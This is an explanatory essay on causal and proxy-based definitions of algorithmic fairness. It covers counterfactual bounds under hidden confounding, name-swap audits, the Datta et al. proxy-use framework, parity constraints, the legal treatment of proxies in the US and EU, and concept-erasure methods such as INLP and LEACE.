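Nobody can assign race at random, so analysts usually have only records and face hidden confounding, where an unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. Suppose that X equals A for everyone in the records. A may determine X, or family background may determine both. Changing A would change X for everyone in the first case and for nobody in the second. Unlike the two coin models, these two models predict different results for an experiment that assigns A at random, but nobody can run that experiment.

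*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives the example of predicting prison sentences. The records contain race, offence and criminal history, but often omit housing, family background and birthplace. A model that looks fair when we ignore these omissions may be unfair once we allow for them. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) credits Shpitser's 2013 work with a version of the recanting witness condition that covers hidden common causes.

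### Reporting a range

If many models fit the data, an analyst can report the smallest and largest effect that any of them allows. Wu and colleagues do this by sorting people into response types. If X and its only cause A each have two values, there are just four ways for X to respond to A:

| Type | X when A = 0 | X when A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies A | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses A | 1 | 0 |
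| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

However complicated the noise is, it only determines which type a person is, so the unknowns are the shares of the types. In the coin example, the shares of the "copies" and "always 1" types must add up to a half to match the data, and so must the shares of the "reverses" and "always 1" types. The share of people whose X depends on A can then be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 in the independent model, which has only the two constant types, and 1 in the flipping model, which has only the other two.

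With more variables, the observed frequencies and the effect of interest are still sums of the shares of type combinations. Finding the largest and smallest possible effect is therefore a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The resulting bounds are the tightest that the data and the causal graph allow.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four two-valued variables, where they knew the true effects. Without hidden confounding, the true path-specific effect was 0.1793, and their bounds were 0.1772 and 0.1836. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.2605 and 0.2656. If we tolerate effects of up to 0.1, the new bounds prove the decision unfair, while the old ones are too wide to show whether it is. On Adult, a standard dataset of census records, they bounded the effect of changing the protected attribute for eight groups of people.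 By the same threshold, outcomes were unfair for four groups, fair for one and undecided for three.

Hidden confounding made the bounds much less useful. In a second simulation that included it, Wu and colleagues bounded the effect for four groups, and every interval was exactly 1 wide. For one group, the true effect was 0.1507 and the bounds were −0.4548 and 0.5452. The effect is a difference between two probabilities, so it must lie between −1 and 1 even without any data. The data halved that range but were not enough to determine whether the effect was positive or negative.

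The method also assumes that the causal graph is right. Another limitation is that the number of response types grows very quickly with the number of causes. A two-valued variable with five two-valued causes has 2³² response types, or about 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues point out that only the variables responsible for the ambiguity need this treatment, which makes some larger problems manageable.

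### Asking how strong the confounding would have to be

Bounds that allow any amount of hidden confounding are often too wide to use. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the confounding and calculates how unfair a model could be within that limit.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, applied this to the law school data. They first built a fair predictor, assuming that the noise in students' earlier grades was independent of the noise in their entrance exam scores. They then assumed a correlation p between the two and refitted the causal equations. They used the new equations to compute what each student's grades and exam score would have been in another racial group, and fed these to the original predictor. The average squared change in its output measures how unfair the predictor would be if the correlation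 were real. An analyst can also find the smallest correlation that would make the predictor unacceptable and ask experts whether a correlation of that size is plausible.

Unfairness rose noticeably as p moved away from zero, then grew slowly until p was about 0.9. At every value of p, it stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one using all the features and one leaving out only race. But this comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness by how far their outputs were from the fair predictor's, without recomputing those outputs for students whose race had changed. The method also covers only confounding between the features, not between race and either a feature or the outcome.

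Schröder and colleagues allow for hidden variables that affect both the protected attribute and other variables. A number Γ, which is at least 1, limits how much the hidden variables' distribution among people who actually have a given value of the protected attribute may differ from their distribution if everyone were assigned that value. When Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. They derive bounds on the direct and indirect effects for each Γ, and train a predictor to keep these effects small even in the worst case.

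In a simulation with hidden confounding, the bounds on the direct effect averaged 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.05 to 0.06 for a model trained to be fair on the assumption of no confounding, and 0.00 to 0.01 for the proposed model. On survey data from American prisoners, the ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the proposed model predicted similar lengths. Similar predictions are a form of output parity, however, and nobody knows the true causal effects in these data. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough, and analysts must choose Γ from subject knowledge or rules of thumb.

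### Stronger assumptions about the equations

Another response is to assume enough about the equations to get a single answer. A common assumption is that they are invertible, meaning that when the causes are held fixed, each value of the noise produces a different result. We can then work out a person's noise exactly, as we did from the test score in the screening example.

But invertibility alone is not enough to determine counterfactuals from data. Both coin models are invertible, yet they give opposite counterfactuals. The same can happen with continuous scores. Suppose Q = U in group 0, where U is symmetric around zero. In group 1, Q could be 0.8 + U or 0.8 − U, and the distribution of scores would be the same either way. A person with a score of 2 in group 0 would have scored 2.8 in group 1 under the first equation and −1.2 under the second.

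To rule out the second equation, we have to assume that more noise means a higher score in both groups. If U is also independent of A, people keep their rank when their group changes, so someone at the 70th percentile of group 0 would be at the 70th percentile of group 1. This is Silva's case where a person's two potential scores have a correlation of 1. Assuming this correlation gives a definite answer, but no experiment can check the assumption.

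Recent methods use neural networks to generate the counterfactuals. In *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, Kher and colleagues (2025) do this without assuming invertibility. They train one network to produce a person's features from the protected attribute and noise, and another to infer the likely noise given the features. An extra training penalty pushes the counterfactuals, when averaged, to match what an intervention would produce. They then train a predictor to give outputs with the same distribution for real and generated features. They report a better balance between fairness and accuracy than an earlier method.

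A flexible network cannot supply information that is missing from the data. Kher and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of practical cases are not identifiable, so they add a "near-world" assumption, which keeps each counterfactual as close as possible to the person's actual features. In the coin example, X doesn't change in the closest counterfactual, so under this assumption we would choose the independent model and judge the employer's rule fair. If the flipping model were true, that judgment would be wrong for every applicant. The assumption may often be reasonable, but when the data fit more than one counterfactual, it favours the conclusion that the forbidden factor made little difference.

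### Whether the question has an answer

All these methods assume there is a fact about what would have happened if the forbidden factor had been different. Some critics deny this when the factor is race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that discrimination should not be defined as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person. In this view, race is not a separate trait that can vary, even in principle, while the rest of the person stays the same.

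Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. They argue that Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not causes or effects of it. If every Catholic attended a Saturday service at a temple instead, a modular graph would treat "Catholic" as the same category with one changed effect. Similarly, they say, the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so an arrow from sex to choice of department, as in the usual graph of the Berkeley admissions case, wrongly treats the two as separate.

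Pearl has answered related criticisms by saying that we can reason about an intervention even if nobody could carry it out. That does not answer this objection, which is about what the intervention means. The coin example has a right answer that nobody can discover, but if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the question of what a woman's career would have been had she been a man may have no right answer. Their argument is much weaker for other forbidden factors, such as a hint in a prompt, which a tester can delete without changing what the rest of the prompt means.

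One approach is to study the signal of race or caste that a decision-maker receives. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, observes that many experiments on discrimination change a signal of race rather than anyone's race. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, mentions a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children. Researchers can run such an experiment without a theory of what a child's life would have been like in another caste, because they only have to vary what teachers believe about who wrote the exam.

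This reply answers only part of the original question, because it leaves out how caste affected the child's education before the exam. Weinberger also accepts that whether something counts as a signal of race still depends partly on sociology and on moral judgements about discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, argue that perceptions of race are often bound up with perceptions of other features that matter to a decision. For instance, an employer might read "assertive" in a reference as praise for an applicant of one race and as a warning about an applicant of another. Changing the signal then changes what the rest of the application means to the employer.

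### What a swapped name tests

Swapping the name on a CV is a test of this kind. When a computer model makes the decision, the tester can run it on both versions and observe the counterfactual result, which would otherwise be unobservable. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two decisions is due to the name.

Attributing the change to race also requires excludability, the assumption that people respond to the race a name suggests and not to something else it suggests, such as social class. Butler and Homola tested this assumption in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, using an audit with many invented identities and detailed public records, and concluded that the evidence justifies using such names. But they studied human responses, and a language model may have learned other associations with the same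 names. Testers therefore need to check excludability for the model too, for example by swapping names that suggest the same race but different class backgrounds.

The rest of the CV can also affect what an audit measures. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that an audit isolates race only if changing the signal of race leaves the applicant the same in other relevant ways. Suppose a CV lists the presidency of a Black students' association. If the name is changed to a typically White one, a different decision might be a response to the unusual combination. Removing the association as well would remove evidence of leadership.

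Even if swapping names never changes the decision, whatever the name or CV, the test misses the factor's effects on the rest of the application. Suppose the CV records X from the coin example and the employer's model accepts everyone with X = 1. Swapping the name doesn't change X, so the employer's model passes the test whether the independent model or the flipping model is true. But in the flipping model, every applicant's decision depends on their group.

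## Proxies and the case for looking inside the model

Even when data can't show what would have happened to an applicant had they belonged to another group, an auditor with a copy of the model can investigate whether it infers the forbidden factor from its other inputs and whether that inference affects its decisions.

A proxy is a variable or internal quantity that can stand in for the forbidden factor. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a proxy's capacity, which is how well it predicts the factor, from its use, which is whether it helps to produce the decision. Proxies often have capacity without being used. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photographs of faces. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but that doesn't mean every face recognition system trained on them uses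 this ability to anyone's disadvantage.

Capacity also varies with the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring tool worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which of these correlations should count.

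### Four ways to decide on a loan

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* why a model's use of a forbidden factor is hard to detect from outside. They imagine a bank that knows each applicant's zip code and level of interest in a loan. Zip codes w1 and w2 are mainly white, b1 and b2 are mainly Black, and interest is unrelated to race.

- **Explicit use:** The bank reads each applicant's race and uses it to decide.
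- **Inferred use:** The bank lends to people in w1 and w2, so zip code takes the place of race.
- **No use:** The bank lends to people in w1 and b1, which might both be suburbs. This group of zip codes is not associated with race.
- **Masked use:** The bank favours w1 and w2 but hides the pattern by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan, who will probably decline.

A bank can mask discrimination by accepting exactly the same share of applicants from white and Black areas. Suppose half the applicants in every zip code are keen to borrow and the other half are uninterested. If the bank makes offers only to keen applicants in white areas and only to uninterested applicants in Black areas, it accepts half of each group, but no keen applicant from a Black area gets a loan.

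Comparing acceptance rates reveals explicit and inferred use but not masked use. Changing an applicant's zip code from w1 to b2 doesn't distinguish masked use from no use, because the decision changes in both cases. An auditor who compared keen applicants separately would see the pattern, but would first have to suspect that interest mattered. Someone who can read the program finds a step that sorts applicants by whether they live in a white or Black area.

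### Measuring association and influence

To make this precise, Datta and colleagues split a program into an intermediate computation and the rest of the program, which takes the result of that computation as an input. They then measure two things.

The first is the association between the intermediate result X and the forbidden factor A. They use normalised mutual information:

d(X, A) = 1 − [H(X | A) + H(A | X)] / H(X, A)

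Here H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once we know A, H(A | X) is the uncertainty that remains about A once we know X, and H(X, A) is the total uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 when X and A are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

The second is influence. Suppose we pick two people at random and run the program on the first, but substitute the second person's intermediate result. The influence is the probability that this changes the first person's decision.

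A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate computation has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ. Suppose the four zip codes are equally large and completely segregated. In the masked program, the condition "lives in a white area" has an association of 1. Its influence is 0.5, because half of all random pairs come from different kinds of area and the decision flips for each of those pairs. In the no-use program, the condition "lives in w1 or b1" also has an influence of 0.5, but its association is 0.

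Association has to be measured in both directions. A full zip code usually predicts race, so a one-way measure would flag the no-use bank merely for reading zip codes. The drawback of a two-way measure is that detailed variables get low scores. Tschantz gives the example of a gym locker number, which reveals the user's sex if the changing rooms are segregated by sex. Sex does not predict the locker number, so the number scores low, and only a step that converts it into a changing room would score high.

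In the screening example, where the score is the test result minus the neighbourhood (S = Q − N), neighbourhood has an association of about 0.36 with group membership. With a cut-off of zero and noise of standard deviation 1, its influence on the decision is about 0.18. The decision's association with group membership is below 0.0001, so the neighbourhood penalty barely shows in the acceptance rates even though it is easy to find inside the model. The test result is also associated with group membership, and we can't determine from these measurements whether the employer may use it.

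### Why the definition depends on the program's text

It would be neater to define proxy use by what a model does, however someone happened to write it. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all of the following properties:

- **Explicit use:** If the model receives the forbidden factor and the factor can change its output, the model uses the factor.
- **Preprocessing:** Replacing an input with a formula that always recovers its value from the other inputs doesn't end the use. A bank can't excuse itself by working out race instead of asking for it.
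- **Dummy inputs:** Adding or removing an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- **Independence:** If the inputs are statistically independent of the factor, the model does not use it.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives the proof, which relies on a proxy that cancels out. We can reconstruct the idea with coins. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let C = A xor B, as in the earlier flipping model. Then C alone is independent of A.

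1. Start with a model that outputs A xor B. It receives A, and A can change the output, so it uses A.
2. Give the model C as an extra input that it ignores. It still uses A.
3. A always equals B xor C, so replace A with that formula. The model now computes (B xor C) xor B, and by the preprocessing property it still uses A.
4. This expression always equals C, so the model ignores B and we can remove B. The model that remains reads C and outputs C, and it should still use A.

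But C is independent of A, so by the independence property the model does not use A, which is a contradiction. Datta and colleagues avoid it by applying their definition to the program as written, so "(B xor C) xor B" has proxy use of A and "C" does not, although both give the same output for every input.

### Finding and repairing proxies

The detection algorithm estimates the association and influence of every sub-expression in a program, using a sample of people whose group the auditor knows. It reports every sub-expression that reaches both thresholds. A person then judges whether each reported use is acceptable, since business necessity, for instance, may excuse some proxies.

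To repair an unacceptable use, the algorithm tries replacing the sub-expression, or nearby parts of the program, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring the association or the influence down to its threshold, it keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least. It repeats this until no unacceptable use remains. Datta and colleagues prove that detection finds every use that meets their definition and that repair always finishes.

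They tried the method on the Adult census dataset, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as an accepted loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no conditions. The tree's first condition concerned "relationship", a field whose values include "husband" and "wife". Weerts and colleagues counted 19,715 men and one woman among the dataset's husbands, and 2,328 women and three men among its wives.

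The repaired tree still began with the relationship condition. The algorithm had replaced a deeper condition, about education, with a constant, which made the relationship condition much less influential and reduced the whole tree's association with gender. The guarantee only keeps proxy use below set thresholds, so a repaired model may still compute the proxy and act on it a little.

Deleting the relationship field is not a reliable alternative. In the companion paper, Datta and colleagues deleted it and retrained the tree, with marital status as the protected attribute. The new tree's predictions had little association with marital status, but it contained a new proxy made from age, sex and capital losses, whose association and influence were both 0.1. They also tested how much repair changes a model's predictions by inserting an artificial proxy for alcohol use into models that predict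 students' grades. The share of predictions that stayed the same after repair fell in proportion to the proxy's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

A smaller case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, is less convincing. It concerned promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, where the fire department promoted nobody because too few minority candidates had qualified. Datta and colleagues wrote the promotion rule as a tree with one branch for lieutenants and one for captains. The whole tree had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while the branches had 0.051 and 0.060. This fits their argument that a whole rule can hide stronger associations in its parts, but the differences are small. An auditor could also have found them without the tree, by comparing outcomes separately for each rank.

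The Japanese Credit data cover 125 applicants and come with expert rules, one of which rejects unemployed, unmarried women. The researchers removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree. They found an association with gender of 0.005 for the whole tree and 0.020 for its first condition, joblessness. A value of 0.005 could easily arise by chance in a sample this small, and a lender could probably justify considering joblessness anyway.

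### What the method cannot reach

The implementation handles decision trees, random forests, linear models and rule lists. Even in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, the number of possible sub-expressions grows exponentially with the model's size. A deep neural network written in the same language would be prohibitively large, and Datta and colleagues expect such models to need new methods of abstraction.

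A proxy may also be spread across several expressions. The algorithm can recognise a proxy formed by two terms of a sum, in any order, but it can miss one formed by many different expressions that each have a weak influence but have a strong influence together. This is a serious gap for neural networks, which often spread a single concept over many activations.

The method assumes a cooperative model owner. Someone who wanted to hide a proxy could rewrite the program so that no single expression contained it. The auditor also needs data that record each person's group and resemble the people the model will judge. If the data don't show the association between a proxy and a group, the algorithm will not detect the proxy, and no human will get the chance to correct it.

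### When two models always agree

The coin programs "C" and "(B xor C) xor B" always give the same output. Does it matter that the second computes A as an intermediate step?

If two programs always make the same decisions, there is a good case that nobody should care whether one of them computes race along the way. No applicant would be better or worse off under either program, and no test of the outputs could reveal which one a bank was running. Anyone can also take a program that doesn't use race and add steps that compute race and then undo the computation, and software that simplifies code would delete those steps. It seems odd for a verdict of discrimination to depend on whether somebody ran that software.

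Moving to a new population doesn't distinguish the programs either, since they agree on every possible input. But their shared behaviour can be harmless in one population and harmful in another. If B were always 0 in the new population, C would equal A, and both programs would sort people perfectly by the forbidden factor.

In practice, however, people usually call behaviour "identical" after comparing only acceptance rates, or decisions on one dataset, and then the internals help to predict what will happen elsewhere. The original model computes A xor B, which equals C for everyone in the first population but may not in another. The masked bank accepts half of each group only because half of all applicants are keen. If 80% were keen, it would accept 80% of applicants in white areas and 20% in Black areas. The screening model gives the two groups equal average scores only because the neighbourhood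 matches the group for nine people in ten. In a less segregated city, where it matched for six in ten, group 1 would average 0.2 and group 0 would average −0.4.

The internals also matter if someone later changes the model. If a program infers race and then cancels its effect on the output, retraining only the final steps could bring that effect back, because the earlier steps still compute race. If an engineer deliberately wrote the code that infers race, it may also be evidence of intent.

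But computing the factor is not always a bad sign. The counterfactually fair score from earlier, Q − 0.8A, uses A to remove A's influence on the test. It counts as explicit use under Datta and colleagues' definition, and a human judge would have to excuse it. A model's behaviour on all possible inputs is therefore what matters for the people it judges. Its internals are evidence about its behaviour on untested inputs and about the effects of future changes.

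### Whether cancelling out is an excuse

Kilbertus and colleagues accept cancellation as an excuse and even use it as a remedy. They choose an observable proxy P, such as a name, because we can imagine changing someone's name more easily than changing their race. A predictor R exhibits no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

for all values p and p′. Setting P also changes everything that P causes. Suppose a feature X rises by β whenever P rises by 1. A predictor that reads only X never receives P but still depends on it. The predictor X − βP does receive P, and the two influences cancel, so it passes this test. It fails Datta and colleagues' test if P is sufficiently associated with the forbidden factor and influential.

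The masked bank shows a weakness of this definition. If we treat the type of area as the proxy, the bank accepts the keen half of applicants when we move everyone to a white area and the other half when we move everyone to a Black area. The distribution of decisions is the same in both cases, so there is no proxy discrimination by this definition. Kilbertus and colleagues also define a stricter, individual version, which requires the distribution to be the same among people who share the same other features. The bank fails that version because changing the area reverses the decision for every keen applicant.

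The method of Datta and colleagues needs the program but no causal graph, while that of Kilbertus and colleagues needs a valid causal graph and the size of effects such as β. An ordinary regression of X on P can get β wrong, because the forbidden factor may affect both. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test their procedure on data.

Tschantz treats the disagreement about cancellation as one of several choices in defining proxy discrimination. Definitions also differ on whether the final decisions must be associated with the forbidden factor, and on whether the model must use the variable because it predicts that factor. This last condition matters for a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The test result is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia would rely on it heavily, but only because it helps predict the disease.

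Tschantz concludes that no combination of these conditions is clearly necessary and sufficient. He thinks any attempt to precisely define and eliminate proxy discrimination will either use an artificially narrow concept or forbid almost all classification. This is a good reason not to let an (ε, δ) threshold alone decide whether a model discriminates by proxy. The thresholds can still pick out computations for people to judge, which is how Datta and colleagues use them.

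### How equalising outputs can create proxies

Some proxies result from attempts to make a model's outputs fair. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studies methods that use the forbidden factor during training to equalise acceptance rates across groups, but withhold it when the model makes decisions. A model trained this way can favour the disadvantaged group only by favouring people who resemble its members.

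In a simulated hiring dataset, past employers had hired based only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A model trained to equalise hiring rates nearly did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

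The screening model, S = Q − N, could have come from an employer that wanted the groups to have equal average scores but was not allowed to use A. Scoring people on Q − wN leaves a gap of 0.8 − 0.8w between the groups' averages, which is zero only when w is 1. The deduction is meant to help group 0, which has the lower test scores, but the tenth of its members who live in neighbourhood 1 lose a full point.

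Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The real admission rates for men and women were almost equal, so they simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections before training. The other features revealed little about gender. Even so, when the researchers added the parity constraint, 43 applicants in the test data went from accepted to rejected. Five of them were women whose other features were more typical of men.

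*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) builds on this case by pointing out that the constraint favours applicants in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. Over time, this could reinforce the imbalance that the constraint is meant to correct.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that, for any pair of acceptance rates, the most accurate rule sets a separate cut-off for each group. This preserves the ranking within each group, but it requires the model to use group membership openly. If the other inputs fully reveal the group, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and apply separate cut-offs internally. They consider such a model "no less legally suspect" than one that reads the group directly. They add that parity constraints give developers an incentive to include features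 that predict only the group.

The admissions experiment used artificial discrimination and a single training method, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is general. When the groups' qualifications differ and the model isn't given group membership, it can equalise acceptance rates only by using proxies or ignoring qualifications. Training for output parity can therefore produce the internal dependence that an auditor would want to remove.

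### How the law treats proxies

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment covers decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic and the intentional use of proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that harm a protected group without adequate justification. When a model learns a proxy that nobody intended, the legal issue is usually disparate impact. Employers can defend such practices as a business necessity, a defence that Tschantz says has become very easy to meet.

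European law has a similar division between direct and indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and defendants can rarely justify it. Weerts and colleagues argue that some algorithms are inherently discriminatory in this direct sense. A claimant would have to show that a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic (capacity) and that it significantly influenced a worse outcome for the claimant (use). The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. British courts found direct discrimination against men when a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

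An average measure of association can mislead, as the pool case shows. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, so its association with sex across all visitors might have been weak. In Adult, the relationship field has a mutual information score of only 0.271 with sex, but Weerts and colleagues consider the values "husband" and "wife" almost certainly inextricably linked to sex. They don't consider country of birth inextricably linked to race, even though all 23 people from Laos in the data belong to one racial category, because the sample is tiny and the European court has refused to presume that everyone from a country shares an ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues warn that passing their tests would not show that an algorithm is lawful, since courts apply the idea of an inextricable link inconsistently and recognise other forms of direct discrimination.

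In April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the Bureau will still treat a lender's use of neutral criteria as intentional discrimination if the lender adopted them as proxies, and the rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

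The courts may not accept the Bureau's reading. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit. If the Bureau's reading survives, a borrower who sues under the credit act will need evidence that the lender meant to use a proxy, and finding the proxy inside the model would not be enough.

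## Removing the factor from internal representations

If a model infers the forbidden factor from its other inputs, researchers can try to delete that information from its activations so that later layers can't use it. This is called concept erasure. Some versions have exact mathematical guarantees, but these are about group statistics.

### Training against an adversary

An early method trains two networks, an encoder and an adversary, against each other. The encoder turns the input into a vector of activations, which a classifier uses for the main task and the adversary uses to predict the forbidden factor, A. Training improves the adversary's predictions, while adjusting the encoder to improve the classifier's predictions and worsen the adversary's. Engineers usually do this with a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes activations through unchanged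 but reverses the training signal on its way back to the encoder, so the signal adjusts the encoder to make A harder to predict instead of easier.

An encoder's vectors can still contain information about A when the adversary does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. In one experiment, an encoder learned to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and the tweet's dialect stood in for the author's race. The data were balanced so that race didn't help with the task, but a classifier could still predict race from the encoder's vectors with 64.5% accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the adversary's accuracy to 49.0%, about chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker reached 56.0%, although it had the same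 architecture and training data as the adversary. Across four combinations of task and attribute, attackers reached between 56.0% and 63.1%.

The leak probably occurs because the encoder only has to defeat an adversary that is still learning, while the attacker trains on fixed representations. Using larger adversaries, a heavier penalty or several adversaries at once reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Later researchers therefore train new classifiers after erasure to test whether the factor can still be recovered, though a different classifier might succeed where these fail.

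### Projecting the factor away

Another approach leaves the model as it is and edits its activations with linear algebra. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict A from the activations. It computes a weighted sum, so it responds to only one direction in the space of activations.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of directions it ignores.
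3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than chance.

One round is usually not enough, because several directions may each partly predict A. When A has two values, each round removes one dimension. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that repeated projection also shrinks the vectors, eventually to zero. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection, based on the groups' averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also disturbed the relationships between the remaining word vectors less.

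*LEACE* (2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. Activations are linearly guarded if no linear predictor of A does better than a constant guess, for any convex measure of error, a class that includes the usual training objectives. The paper proves that this holds exactly when the groups have the same average activations:

E[X | A = 0] = E[X | A = 1],

where X is the activation vector. For a convex measure, a linear predictor's average error on a group is at least the error it would make if every member sat at the group's average. If the averages coincide, everyone sits at the same point, and the predictor can do no better than a constant. If the averages differ, a predictor that leans slightly in the direction of the difference beats the constant.

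Many edits would equalise the averages. The LEACE method, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

The formula first subtracts the overall average from x. W then "whitens" the result, so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P keeps only the part correlated with A, which is a single direction if A has two values. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the resulting vector from the original x. The smallest edit is usually an oblique projection, whereas earlier methods projected at right angles to the unwanted direction.

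The guarantee at one layer covers only linear predictors, but later layers are nonlinear. *LEACE* therefore also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the edit at every layer in turn.

If both groups have the same average activations, every linear score computed from those activations also has the same average in both groups. This is parity in expectation, the weak form of output parity, and it doesn't ensure equal acceptance rates.

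### Linear erasure in the screening example

The screening model has two activations, the test score Q and the neighbourhood N. Group 1 averages 0.8 higher than group 0 on both. The groups' averages on a linear score aQ + bN therefore differ by 0.8(a + b), which is zero only if b = −a. Apart from an added constant, every linear score that satisfies the guarantee is thus a multiple of Q − N, which is the original screening score and includes the neighbourhood penalty.

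If the noise U has a standard deviation of 1, the LEACE formula replaces Q with 0.49 + 0.92(Q − N) and N with 0.49 − 0.08(Q − N). Suppose the employer had been scoring applicants on the test alone, which we assumed was permitted. Before erasure, two applicants with a test score of 0.5 would have received the same result. After erasure, the activation that held the test score is 0.95 for the applicant in neighbourhood 0 and 0.03 for the one in neighbourhood 1, so an edit meant to remove group membership has added a penalty for living where group 1 lives.

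With only two features, linear erasure forces the employer to use the forbidden proxy or give everyone the same score. A real network has thousands of activations, so it has more ways to cancel the 0.8 gap between the groups. But any linear score that uses the test must still offset that gap with something else that differs between them.

The edit may not hide the group either. If U has a standard deviation of 0.1, we can guess that an applicant belongs to group 0 whenever Q − N is above −0.1, and be right 76% of the time. A rule with several cut-offs is right 86% of the time. Both results are consistent with the theorem, because the number of wrong guesses after applying a cut-off is not a convex measure of error.

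An eraser given each applicant's group could instead subtract the groups' average difference from each feature, giving Q − 0.8A and N − 0.8A. The first is U, the counterfactually fair score. The second is either 0 or 1 in group 0 and either −0.8 or 0.2 in group 1, so it reveals the group with certainty, whereas N alone revealed it nine times in ten. The subtraction satisfies the linear guarantee, but if a later layer is nonlinear, it gives that layer more information about the group.

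### Decisions with more than two options

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies new classifiers trained on erased activations. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier's yes-or-no decisions can't leak A. A rule that predicts A from the decision is itself a linear score with a cut-off, so any leak through the decision would already be a leak from the activations. The proof assumes that the activations are protected against linear scores with a cut-off, which equal averages alone don't ensure. In the screening example, the groups have equal average scores, but their acceptance rates can be very different.

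With more options, the decision can reveal A completely. Suppose people in group 1 have activations near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), people in group 0 have activations near (−1, 1) or (1, −1), and all four clusters are the same size. Both groups average (0, 0), so the activations are linearly guarded. A classifier can still be trained to choose among four options, one for each corner. Each option's score is linear and has the same average in both groups, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and the chosen option reveals the group.

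This matters for language models, which choose each word or word fragment from thousands of options. Ravfogel and colleagues note that earlier work had assumed a language model's final layer could not recover an erased concept because that layer is linear. Their theorem shows that a leaking classifier exists when the data form clusters like these, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

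### What perfect erasure would guarantee

Suppose an eraser went further and made the activations fully independent of A, so that no predictor could recover A from them. Any decision computed from those activations alone would also be independent of A, however many options there were, because further processing cannot add information about A that the activations don't contain.

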